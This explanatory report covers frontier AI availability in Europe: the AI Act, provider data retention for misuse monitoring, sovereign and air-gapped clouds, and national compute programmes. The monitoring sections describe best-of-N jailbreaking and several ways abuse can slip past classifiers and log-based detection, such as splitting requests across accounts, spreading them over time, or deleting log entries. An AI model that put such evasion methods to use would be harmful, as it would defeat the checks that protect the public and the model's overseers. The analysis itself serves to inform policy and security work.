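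On 10 September, after the study ended, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported the end of a longer wait. The article concerned cybersecurity and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the model was probably one that Anthropic shares only with selected organizations. If so, this was not a delayed public release.

The AI Act could still change this pattern. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw a model from the market. GovAI's researchers warn that enforcement could create new barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

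One of the duties is to publish a summary of a model's training data. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and found 20 others missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Most developers said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but did not specify the version. This suggests that at least some developers released models in Europe before finishing the paperwork, rather than delaying their European release. They may become more cautious if the Commission starts fining them for such gaps.

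## Safety monitoring and the data it needs to keep

A hospital that forbids suppliers to keep patients' letters may be unable to use a model even if it launches in Europe on the same day as in the United States. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default stored prompts and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days to find misuse that no single request reveals. OpenAI requires API customers who want data residency outside the United States to adopt arrangements that limit what OpenAI logs or who can read those logs.

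### What a single request cannot show

Providers check requests as they arrive with classifiers, small models that score a prompt or reply and can block it. A classifier does not need to store anything after scoring, but it has to be fast, which limits how thoroughly it can analyze the text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a compromise in which small classifiers pick out content for a slower model that reasons about it. The slower model sometimes runs in the background so that the user does not have to wait.

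Some misuse looks innocent when a classifier checks each request separately. Suppose someone uses 20 accounts to request 400 fake reviews of a hotel over a month, 20 from each account. One request is for a cheerful paragraph written as a retired couple, and another is for one written as a family with a toddler. Real guests ask for the same kind of help, so nothing in any single request justifies blocking it. A system that can search the whole month's traffic would find 400 glowing reviews of one hotel, but only if it has kept the hotel's name from each request, or something computed from the name.

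Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example from OpenAI in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each conversation could be ordinary research, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, but together they may suggest a planned cyberattack.

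Providers can catch some patterns without keeping any text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as a reason for retention. In this attack, someone keeps rewording a prompt slightly, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each variation had an independent 1 percent chance, 300 of them would give the attacker a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But if a classifier blocks the failed attempts, the provider can detect the attack just by counting the blocks on each account. Counting blocks would miss the hotel reviews, because they never set off the classifier.

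OpenAI counts suspicious cybersecurity requests, even for customers with zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it can limit access to certain models once the activity passes a threshold. The limit may apply to one user, or to the whole organization if the customer does not label its users individually. Zero-retention customers also face an additional check on each request, and an error can interrupt a reply partway through. This could inconvenience a hospital's security team testing the hospital's own software. A classifier looking at one request has less context than a reviewer with access to the surrounding requests, who might see that the work was legitimate.

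### OpenAI's options on the API

OpenAI can keep its default abuse-monitoring logs longer than the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Its data guide describes five other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Prompts and replies kept for monitoring | Review by OpenAI's staff | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days, at OpenAI | Possible | Applies unless the customer has another arrangement |
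| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | No | Customer applies, OpenAI approves |
| Zero data retention | None | No | Customer applies, OpenAI approves |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | No | Customer sets it up and meets extra requirements |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | In encrypted logs at OpenAI | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI, for particular customers and models |
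| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Yes | OpenAI, for particular customers and models |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention have the same effect on the logs. They differ in what happens to content that OpenAI saves for features that need it, such as an earlier conversation the customer wants to continue. Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring can use all of these features. With zero data retention, OpenAI ignores any instruction to save a reply.

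Even then, zero data retention covers only eligible services, which exclude file uploads, batch jobs and fine-tuning. OpenAI may keep content from these until the customer deletes it. A hospital with zero data retention could therefore leave a month of discharge letters on OpenAI's servers by sending them as a batch. OpenAI also keeps any image its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review it, because American law requires the company to report such material.

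The last two rows of the table matter to a customer that has promised its own clients zero retention, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a given model and customer, with advance written notice. For Safety Retention, the withdrawal must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The guide sets no such condition for Private Retention.

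Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. OpenAI does not give the size of the sample. If it kept one request in twenty, about 20 of the 400 hotel reviews would be in the log, which might still be enough to reveal the pattern. Safety Retention would probably keep none of the reviews, because it keeps only what a classifier has already flagged as suspicious.

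### Why a European address changes the log

Only API customers that choose the American region can keep the default logs. OpenAI requires customers that choose any other region to sign an amendment on retention and use one of the alternative arrangements. The guide does not explain why. One plausible reason is that OpenAI's ordinary monitoring depends on systems and reviewers in the United States, so leaving content out of the logs is simpler than building a separate monitoring operation in each region.

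If so, a residency requirement can affect whether a log exists, as well as where it is stored. When the German hospital selects Europe and zero data retention, OpenAI stops keeping a reviewable record of the hospital's letters anywhere. The hospital also becomes responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's policies. The location rule makes the letters more private, but it also makes slow misuse of the hospital's account harder for OpenAI to find.

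In Europe, a customer can meet the condition with any of the options that limit logging or human review, including Private Retention and Safety Retention. For the other eight regions outside the United States, the guide lists only Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention. On a plain reading, if OpenAI withdrew both for a new model, a European customer could still use the model in Europe under one of the replacements, but a Canadian or Emirati customer could not use it in their own region. OpenAI may make exceptions in individual contracts.

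Some safety data can leave the region under any of these arrangements. OpenAI treats classifier results as metadata derived from the content, and its residency commitment does not cover metadata. The hospital's letters might stay in Europe while a record that one of them triggered a warning goes to the United States.

For ChatGPT Business, a subscription for companies that use the finished application, OpenAI instead keeps safety data in the United States, whichever region the customer chooses. This leaves OpenAI's monitoring intact, but a customer that must keep all its data in Europe would not meet that requirement by choosing the European region.

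### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. It made them the first "Covered Models", a category for models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier ones and make misuse riskier. Prompts to these models and their replies had to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

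Little changed for people using Claude's consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept conversations. The rule affected organizations with zero data retention, including those that bought Claude through a cloud company. They had to accept retention or stay with older models. Anthropic let a company turn on retention in one workspace for Fable and keep zero retention in the others. On Microsoft Foundry, companies needed a separate Azure subscription to do this.

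Amazon Bedrock enforces the rule through its data-sharing setting, which a customer must set to allow retention before it can call a Covered Model. Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS, but a customer can't tell from this which country the data is stored in.

American hospitals could use the models if they gave up zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* sets out the terms for customers who handle patient data under HIPAA, the main American health privacy law. A hospital can send patient data to Fable through Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API, which has ordinary retention, but the request returns an error if its organization or workspace has zero data retention switched on. Anthropic's health-data contract therefore allows a 30-day log. For many customers, the obstacle may have been their own security policy or a promise to clients.

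Foreign authorities could also request the data kept in a 30-day log. The hospital group in the earlier cost example summarizes 100,000 documents a month, so the log would hold roughly that many at any time.

OpenAI responded publicly on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed Private Safety Processing. OpenAI says this system will let it keep offering zero retention while it looks for patterns across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the preview with Anthropic's rule and reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

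Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required data retention. EFS can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

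The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates this change, though the article's description of Anthropic as "backing away" from the requirement is fair. In late November, Anthropic's page on Covered Models still gave 30-day retention as the default, and its list of these models had grown to include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The exemption also covers only the Fable models, not Mythos, and only a customer's own internal business applications. A hospital that summarizes its own letters might qualify, while a software company that sells a summarizing tool to hospitals would need separate terms. Anthropic offers the exemption for a limited time and can withdraw it.

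EFS reached customers as a public beta in the last week of November. Kovacs (2026) reported the release on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, and Pogorelec (2026) covered it the next day in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument that effective detection requires storing data, because it let some customers use the same models for months without any data being stored. Anthropic may have judged that established companies posed little risk while its classifiers continued to check each request. Customers' complaints and OpenAI's preview also gave it commercial reasons to grant the exemption. The public record does not show which reason mattered most.

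### Who holds the log, the keys and the alerts

OpenAI and Anthropic both propose to separate the storage of prompts and replies from the search for misuse. The text stays with the customer or in an encrypted store. The provider's software scans it for patterns, and its employees do not normally see it.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
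| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Flagged text, through approved reviewers |
| EFS with every option switched on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | No text, as EFS does not require human review by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer | The category and severity of an alert |
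| OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer, according to the August preview | No text, unless the law requires review |

Under Anthropic's default, reviewers can open retained text only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. With EFS, the flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic says its software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and of stolen customer login details.

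The three parts of EFS (customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review) are optional and separate, so a bank's clients cannot tell from its use of EFS alone where their data is or who may read it. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who store the log themselves pay their cloud company for storing, reading and moving the data.

Those charges include egress fees, which cloud companies typically charge when data leaves their network or moves between regions. The fees suggest that Anthropic's software may analyze the log somewhere other than where the customer keeps it. A customer with a residency requirement, such as the German hospital, could store its log in Frankfurt and still need to ask where the analysis takes place. EFS also doesn't change where the model runs. With global routing, GPUs in another part of the world could process the letters even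 if the hospital's log were in Frankfurt.

The provider's systems can still read the text when the customer holds the keys. To find the 400 hotel reviews, the software has to read them, or have read them earlier and kept some summary, so the customer must let it decrypt the log. Holding the keys protects the customer against curious employees and lets it cut off access, though it would presumably lose the model if it did so.

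Protection against foreign legal orders is less certain. The storage services that Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a European customer that moved its log out of Anthropic's control would often be giving it to another American company. Encryption keys held outside the cloud would help protect the stored copy.

It is similarly unclear who can decrypt the logs kept under OpenAI's Private Retention. In the August preview, OpenAI said that for content on its own infrastructure, the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's personnel would have no copy. The later API guide says only that the logs are encrypted, and it allows human review where the law requires it. OpenAI could not carry out such a review on its own if only the customer could decrypt the text. A hospital worried about American warrants should ask who can decrypt the log, and under what circumstances,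 before relying on the earlier description.

### What monitoring may miss

Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with ordinary logs, so the two systems' likely strengths and weaknesses must be inferred from their designs. Both should detect more than monitoring under plain zero data retention, because they add a search across requests, but they may detect less than monitoring with a 30-day log that the provider holds and its staff can open.

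Misuse spread over several customers is the clearest potential gap. If all 20 accounts behind the hotel reviews belong to one marketing agency, software that searches the agency's log can find the whole pattern. But each log contains only 20 reviews if the accounts belong to 20 companies. OpenAI might then receive 20 mild alerts of the same category, or none, and its staff would not see that every request named the same hotel. Anthropic stresses the need to connect activity "across time and accounts", but its announcement does not specify whether EFS compares the logs of different customers.

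The customer may also be the wrong party to lead the investigation. A hospital whose password has been stolen wants to know about the misuse and is well placed to check which employee was on duty. But if the hospital's own managers are behind the misuse, a private flag only warns them that it has been detected. OpenAI keeps some independence from the customer because it also receives the alert and can restrict the account. Under the system described in Anthropic's announcement, flags go to the customer, but the announcement doesn't cover what happens if the customer ignores one.

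Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, described the original disagreement in similar terms in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia said Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia said this in August, before EFS, which moves Anthropic closer to OpenAI's position. In Gogia's view, zero retention shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

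An alert without text is also hard to judge. OpenAI's staff might know that an account had triggered a severe cybersecurity alert, but not whether the user was a criminal or a hospital engineer checking for weaknesses. An innocent customer can clear up the mistake by sending OpenAI the relevant text, but a law firm or hospital may have a duty not to share it. OpenAI would then have to choose between restricting a customer that may have done nothing wrong and ignoring an alert that may be real.

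An employee with administrator rights over the log storage could also delete or change the entries that would expose them, unless the log is tamper-proof or the system detects gaps. Short retention periods can make misuse harder to detect as well. If the person behind the 400 hotel reviews spread them over a year, a 30-day log would contain only about 33 of them at any time. Logs that the provider holds have the same weakness.

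Customers have to trust that the monitoring software does only what the provider promises. Gogia considers the architecture feasible and sees verification as the harder problem. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes technical guarantees rather than relying on policy alone. One proposed tool is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running. A customer could check this statement and release its keys only to software that the customer or an auditor had examined.

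Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Attackers change their methods, so a provider wants to update its detection software often, but each update is a version that customers have not checked. If customers insist on examining it first, the monitoring falls behind the attackers' methods, but if they accept updates automatically, the attestation proves only that the provider approved the software.

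## Sovereign clouds and disconnected systems

OpenAI and Anthropic can search for misuse and update their detection software because they, or a cloud company working with them, control the machines that run their models. Customers worried about foreign governments may want to weaken that control. Cloud companies sell them sovereign clouds, which limit foreign access or control through location, staff, ownership or technical separation.

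Stanford HAI sorts these offers into three types. In the first, an American company runs the cloud and adds controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. In the second, a local company runs the cloud on licensed American technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defense group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. The third type is a disconnected system, installed on the customer's premises or in a secure facility and cut off from the provider's global network and sometimes from the internet.

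The table adds two offers from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that do not fit neatly into any of the three.

| Offer | Who could receive an order for the data | Who could switch it off | Who installs updates | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Broadly those of the ordinary cloud in the same region |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's German subsidiaries, or Amazon as their owner | AWS | AWS's staff in Europe | None listed on 1 November 2026 |
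| S3NS, Bleu and similar clouds | The local operator, and possibly its owners | The operator | The operator, with software from Google or Microsoft | Only those the developer agrees to supply |
| AWS AI Factories, in the customer's building | The customer or AWS | AWS or the customer | AWS | Claude, with OpenAI's models to follow |
| Disconnected systems | The customer | The customer, unless a license expires | The customer or cleared local staff | Gemini on Google's system |

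### Added controls on an American cloud

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud is its ordinary Azure cloud with extra controls, so it should offer much the same choice of models. Microsoft announced more controls in October. *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026), by the research firm Frontier, distinguishes the finished products from the plans. Customer-held keys are already available for supported services. Another control, Data Guardian, has a European resident oversee remote access by Microsoft's engineers and records their actions in a tamper-evident log. Microsoft is introducing it in stages, and its coverage is still incomplete. Its effectiveness will depend largely on whether the overseers have the expertise that digital escorts on Defense Department systems often lacked.

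Microsoft still runs the service, installs the updates and is subject to American orders. The hospital can use the keys to block Microsoft's access to its stored letters, but it cannot use them to keep the service running if Microsoft withdraws it.

### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with a single region in Brandenburg and a corporate structure under German law. cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, a practitioner's report, says that the cloud's login and domain name systems are separate from those of other AWS regions. According to Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*, its operating staff are EU residents who can do this work only while physically in the EU.

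Stanford HAI discusses this cloud alongside the partner-operated ones but calls its legal protection narrower, because AWS wholly owns it through German subsidiaries. It is closer to the first type in its exposure to foreign orders, since an American court could order Amazon to obtain a file from companies it owns. If the separation works as described, an engineer in Seattle could not simply fetch the file, and the staff in Brandenburg would have to choose between Amazon's instructions and EU law.

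The separation should help more if a cable fails or someone cuts the link to the United States. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports AWS's claim that the cloud can keep operating if it loses its outside connections. AWS planned to test this on 24 October by isolating the cloud from its global network. Two days before the test, Frontier pointed out that a planned test proves nothing yet. AWS has also promised its European staff access to a copy of the source code in an emergency, which they could use to repair the cloud's software but not to train a new AI model.

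AWS's list of available models is easy to misread because it appears on the sovereign cloud's documentation site but covers every AWS region. The sovereign cloud guide links to the same list, where only the rows marked "eusc-de-east-1" apply to Brandenburg. A buyer who missed this might conclude that the sovereign cloud offers Claude and GPT-6. On 1 November 2026, AWS listed only two models for Brandenburg, Nova Pro and Nova Lite, which Amazon released in December 2024.

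| Developer | European Sovereign Cloud | Ordinary AWS in Frankfurt, with processing kept in the EU | GovCloud, for American government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Pro and Lite | Nova 2 Lite and older Nova models | Nova Pro, Lite and Micro |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 other models | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and others |
| OpenAI (closed models) | None | None, as GPT-6 Astra has only global routing | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, among others |
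| xAI | None | None, as Grok 4.7 has only global routing | Grok 4.7 |

AWS's list may be out of date. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*, reported on 25 September that AWS had added three sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, to the sovereign cloud, but the list still did not show them five weeks later. It also did not show Nova 2 Lite or the open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI, which Fröhlich and Söldner, in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, had reported in May that AWS would add in the coming months. But none of these is a closed frontier model, so a hospital that moved from Frankfurt to Brandenburg would have given up Claude.

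The hospital might also lose a safety feature. AWS reportedly serves Gemma 4 in Brandenburg through the bedrock-mantle endpoint. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that this endpoint does not support Guardrails, the company's tool for filtering prompts and replies. The hospital would need its own filter.

When the sovereign cloud launched, Constellation Research expected it to have all the AI services found in any AWS cloud. It includes Bedrock, but with few of Bedrock's models. Amazon's workplace assistant was not on the service list in September, according to *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop* (Dina, 2026).

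Technical separation cannot be the whole explanation, because GovCloud is similarly separate from the other regions. AWSInsider's *Release Radar* (2026) reported in July that Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had become available there. By 1 November GovCloud also had Fable 5.1, at most two months after its release. The American government is a large, long-standing customer. The Brandenburg region, by contrast, is new and may have too little demand or too few suitable chips, or developers may not yet have agreed to put their models there.

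### Local operators and OpenAI for Germany

In a partner-operated cloud, the local company holds the administrators' passwords and the American company supplies the software. Stanford HAI describes this as a shield against foreign demands for data. The protection is strongest if the operator and its owners have no business in the United States, but Thales does, as do Orange and Capgemini, the companies behind Bleu. An American court could claim authority over them, much as the Ontario court did over OVHcloud. Whether the court could then obtain the data would depend on how much control these companies have over the one that runs the cloud.

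Under the license, S3NS also depends on Google for software. Google should not be able to log in and stop S3NS's machines, but it could stop sending software, by choice or because American law required it. Doctors would probably not notice right away, but over the following months S3NS would have to find and repair security flaws in software that Google wrote.

AI models need a further agreement, because the developer has to let another company hold the trained parameters. A model in Google's ordinary cloud is therefore not automatically available from S3NS. Buyers need S3NS's list of models, with version numbers, to compare the two.

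Such an arrangement can involve several companies. OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany in September 2025 as a service for the public sector, to start in 2026. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, would run it in Germany on Microsoft's technology. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI, which would be enough for 250 copies of a large model at 16 GPUs per copy, the figure used in the earlier calculation for DeepSeek's R1.

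Capacity alone would therefore not confine Delos to old or small models. But OpenAI has to supply each new version, Microsoft's platform has to support it, and Delos has to install it, so any of these steps could delay a release. A German ministry would get a local operator and local inference, but it could not inspect the model or keep it after the contract ended. SAP also has a large American business, so Delos is not clearly beyond the reach of American courts.

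### In the customer's building

On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic began offering Claude inside customers' own data centers through a product called AWS AI Factories. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides the space and electricity, AWS installs and operates the machines, and Anthropic sets security requirements that AWS has to meet. The product can serve one customer or a group that customer trusts, such as the agencies of one government. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the organizations that want to use Claude this way.

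*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, and Fable in a limited number of regions. *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same product. This selection is much better than the one in Brandenburg.

The German hospital could keep its letters in its own building throughout inference. Amazon says its operators cannot see prompts and replies, and neither can Anthropic. If so, an American order to AWS might yield no readable data. Wheatley calls these workloads "completely isolated", which goes further than Amazon's description. AWS still manages the machines, which suggests a working connection to them. The hospital would also depend on AWS to keep them running.

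Disconnected systems run without a link to the provider. Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025, so a government can run them without any connection to Google. Microsoft's equivalent, Sovereign Private Cloud, was less complete in October 2026. Frontier lists Foundry Local, which runs AI models on the customer's machines, as planned for release at Microsoft's Ignite conference. A feature that keeps a connected system running when its connection fails was only entering public preview.

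A system that its vendor calls air-gapped may still have hidden dependencies. Stanford HAI reports doubts about how isolated some of these systems are, and warns that many European defense agencies could still be exposed to a remote shut-off because their other systems rely heavily on American cloud companies.

### The life of an air-gapped model

Contracts for air-gapped models are mostly secret, but the main difficulties come from the lack of a network connection. Suppose a European defense ministry licenses a closed model about the size of R1 and runs it in a sealed data center.

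Someone first has to carry in the model, whose 671 gigabytes of parameters fit on one portable drive. The supplier encrypts the drive, because anyone who copied the readable parameters could run the model indefinitely without paying or following the usage rules. Confidential computing offers some protection after delivery, because a key server releases the decryption key only after verifying which software the GPUs are running. In 2025, Google and Nvidia announced this approach for running Gemini on customers' premises. In an air-gapped system, though, the key server must also be on site. The supplier's most valuable secret is then in a building that belongs to a foreign state, whose engineers could spend years trying to extract it. A developer might reasonably refuse, or offer only an older model.

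Licenses are also harder to enforce on air-gapped systems. A hosted service can check the customer's account at every request, but an air-gapped system can't contact the supplier. The supplier can either trust the contract or install a license that expires unless the ministry loads a renewal. An expiring license lets the supplier end access, after a delay, by withholding the renewal. If a ministry with a 12-month license lost its supplier at a random moment, it would have six months left on average and a day in the worst case.

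It should therefore ask whether the model stops working at expiry or only the support ends. Microsoft's documentation for Azure Local, the platform beneath its private cloud, describes a partial stop. In its ordinary connected mode, the system has had to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it does not, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer cannot create new ones.

When the supplier releases a new version, the ministry's staff have to bring it in, scan it, test it on their own work and get security approval. Running the old and new versions side by side would take 32 GPUs instead of 16, and the ministry cannot rent the extra machines from a public cloud for a week. The ministry does gain some stability, because the supplier cannot withdraw a version it relies on while the license lasts. Google, by contrast, withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the Canadian wellness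 application relied on.

An urgent safety fix is harder to deliver. Suppose researchers discover a phrase that makes the model's coding agent delete files. A hosting provider could block the phrase for all its customers within hours. The supplier can warn the ministry by telephone but cannot force it to install a fix. If the ministry accepts new software once a month, the fix will wait about 15 days on average before testing starts. The ministry's staff could write a temporary filter themselves, but if the fault is in the parameters, they will eventually need a new 671-gigabyte set and another round of tests.

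The supplier also cannot see how the ministry uses the model. If an official used it to write 400 fake reviews, or to do something much worse, the ministry would hold any log. The supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests, provide filters that run locally and put limits in the contract, but it cannot check whether staff have turned off the filters, and it has no account to suspend.

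### Classified clouds and the ruling against Anthropic

American agencies have been among the first to use closed models this way. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. The model could read files but not learn from them, so secrets in one user's questions would not appear in later answers. By then, GPT-4 had been public for more than 13 months, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, within two weeks. Later installations should go faster because the system already exists. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and the software company Palantir announced that Claude would run in a Palantir system cleared for data classified up to the secret level.

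A dispute over Claude's military use then showed that a government can also distrust a supplier from its own country. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case.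 The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic denies that it could sabotage a deployed model. Wired reported in March 2026 that an Anthropic executive had told a court that the company had no remote kill switch and could deliver updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. This addresses the concern that a supplier might interfere during an operation, but it addresses less well the concern that a supplier might train unwanted refusals into the next version or decline to supply one. An air gap prevents neither of these. The ruling concerns what Anthropic could do and is not evidence that it tampered with anything.

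A European ministry that buys an American model has the same reasons to worry about the supplier's influence. It also has to consider what the American government might require of the supplier.

### The charge of sovereignty washing

Critics accuse cloud companies of "sovereignty washing", or marketing products as sovereign when customers still depend on the company. Stanford HAI partly agrees, saying that these products give customers more control but come with long-term dependence on American companies. The most viable rivals are also American, so switching suppliers would not remove that dependence.

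The legal part of the charge is the easiest to support. Anthony (2026) reported in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* that a guide graded seven of the largest cloud companies on control, and none had an answer to the American CLOUD Act. Airbus is moving 70 critical applications from AWS to the French cloud company Scaleway to shield sensitive data from American law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*.

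The providers reply that their controls are real and that customers would lose too much by doing without their services. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) calls the product "the only fully featured, independently operated sovereign cloud" and says it has technical controls and legal protections. According to Stanford HAI's summary, OpenAI argues that most countries cannot realistically have their own frontier model and should aim for access to one adapted to their needs.

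OpenAI is probably right about most countries, but its argument does not help a sovereign cloud that has no frontier models. In Brandenburg, the German hospital would have lost access to Claude Opus 5.5, which it could use in Frankfurt without its letters leaving the EU, and the cloud would still have had an American owner. If the hospital was mainly concerned about American orders, it could run Gemma 4 on its own server, with the same parameters and no American operator. The AWS sovereign cloud makes more sense for a hospital that cannot run its own machines and is more worried about losing the service than about a foreign warrant.

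## National computing and model programmes

A government dissatisfied with commercial offers can fund its own computing capacity or AI model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of projects that have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023.

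Forty percent of these countries have only one project. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed investment. The investment figures combine money that governments have spent with money they have only announced, so they are a poor guide to how much computing capacity exists.

### Which countries have AI chips

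In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped the GPUs that customers can rent in public clouds. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large American and Chinese cloud companies, listing every cloud region and the main types of Nvidia AI chip offered in each. They then grouped countries by the best chip available on their territory.

| Group | Best chip for rent | Countries |
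|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | The United States, China and 15 others, including Britain, Germany, India and Japan |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to inference | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including Finland, Norway, Spain and the UAE |

A Spanish hospital that needed a GPU in Spain could not have rented one from any of the six companies. Even within the Compute North, the newest chips were rare. Nine cloud regions in the world offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 against 22, but China's mostly offered V100s because American export controls covered the newer chips.

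Most other countries also had older chips, and export controls do not explain this. One of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said there is no point in spreading the capacity everywhere, because very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development and those who do can usually send the work to the United States without losing much speed.

The census counts regions, not chips, and omits Google's own processors, private clusters and government supercomputers. It therefore classed Finland as a compute desert, even though the country hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

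The grouping is also dated. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so at least 21 would be needed to hold the 671 gigabytes of parameters in DeepSeek's R1. The OECD, which now collects this data automatically from seven cloud companies, rates the V100 as capable of inference and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further training) but not of training a new model. In the 2025 follow-up census that ITPro reported, 24 countries had chips suited to training, up from 17. Part of the increase may be due to the three European cloud companies that the researchers added to the census.

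### Who operates the data centers

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers a wider range of facilities and examines who runs them. In 2024 its researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about sovereign computing projects in each of 193 countries. They read the sources it found, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment.

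Companies from the host country operate projects that account for only 11 percent of that investment, compared with 48 percent for American companies. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 percent. If host-country companies turned out to run most of these projects, their share would be much closer to the American one. American companies account for about 75 percent of the investment whose operator is known.

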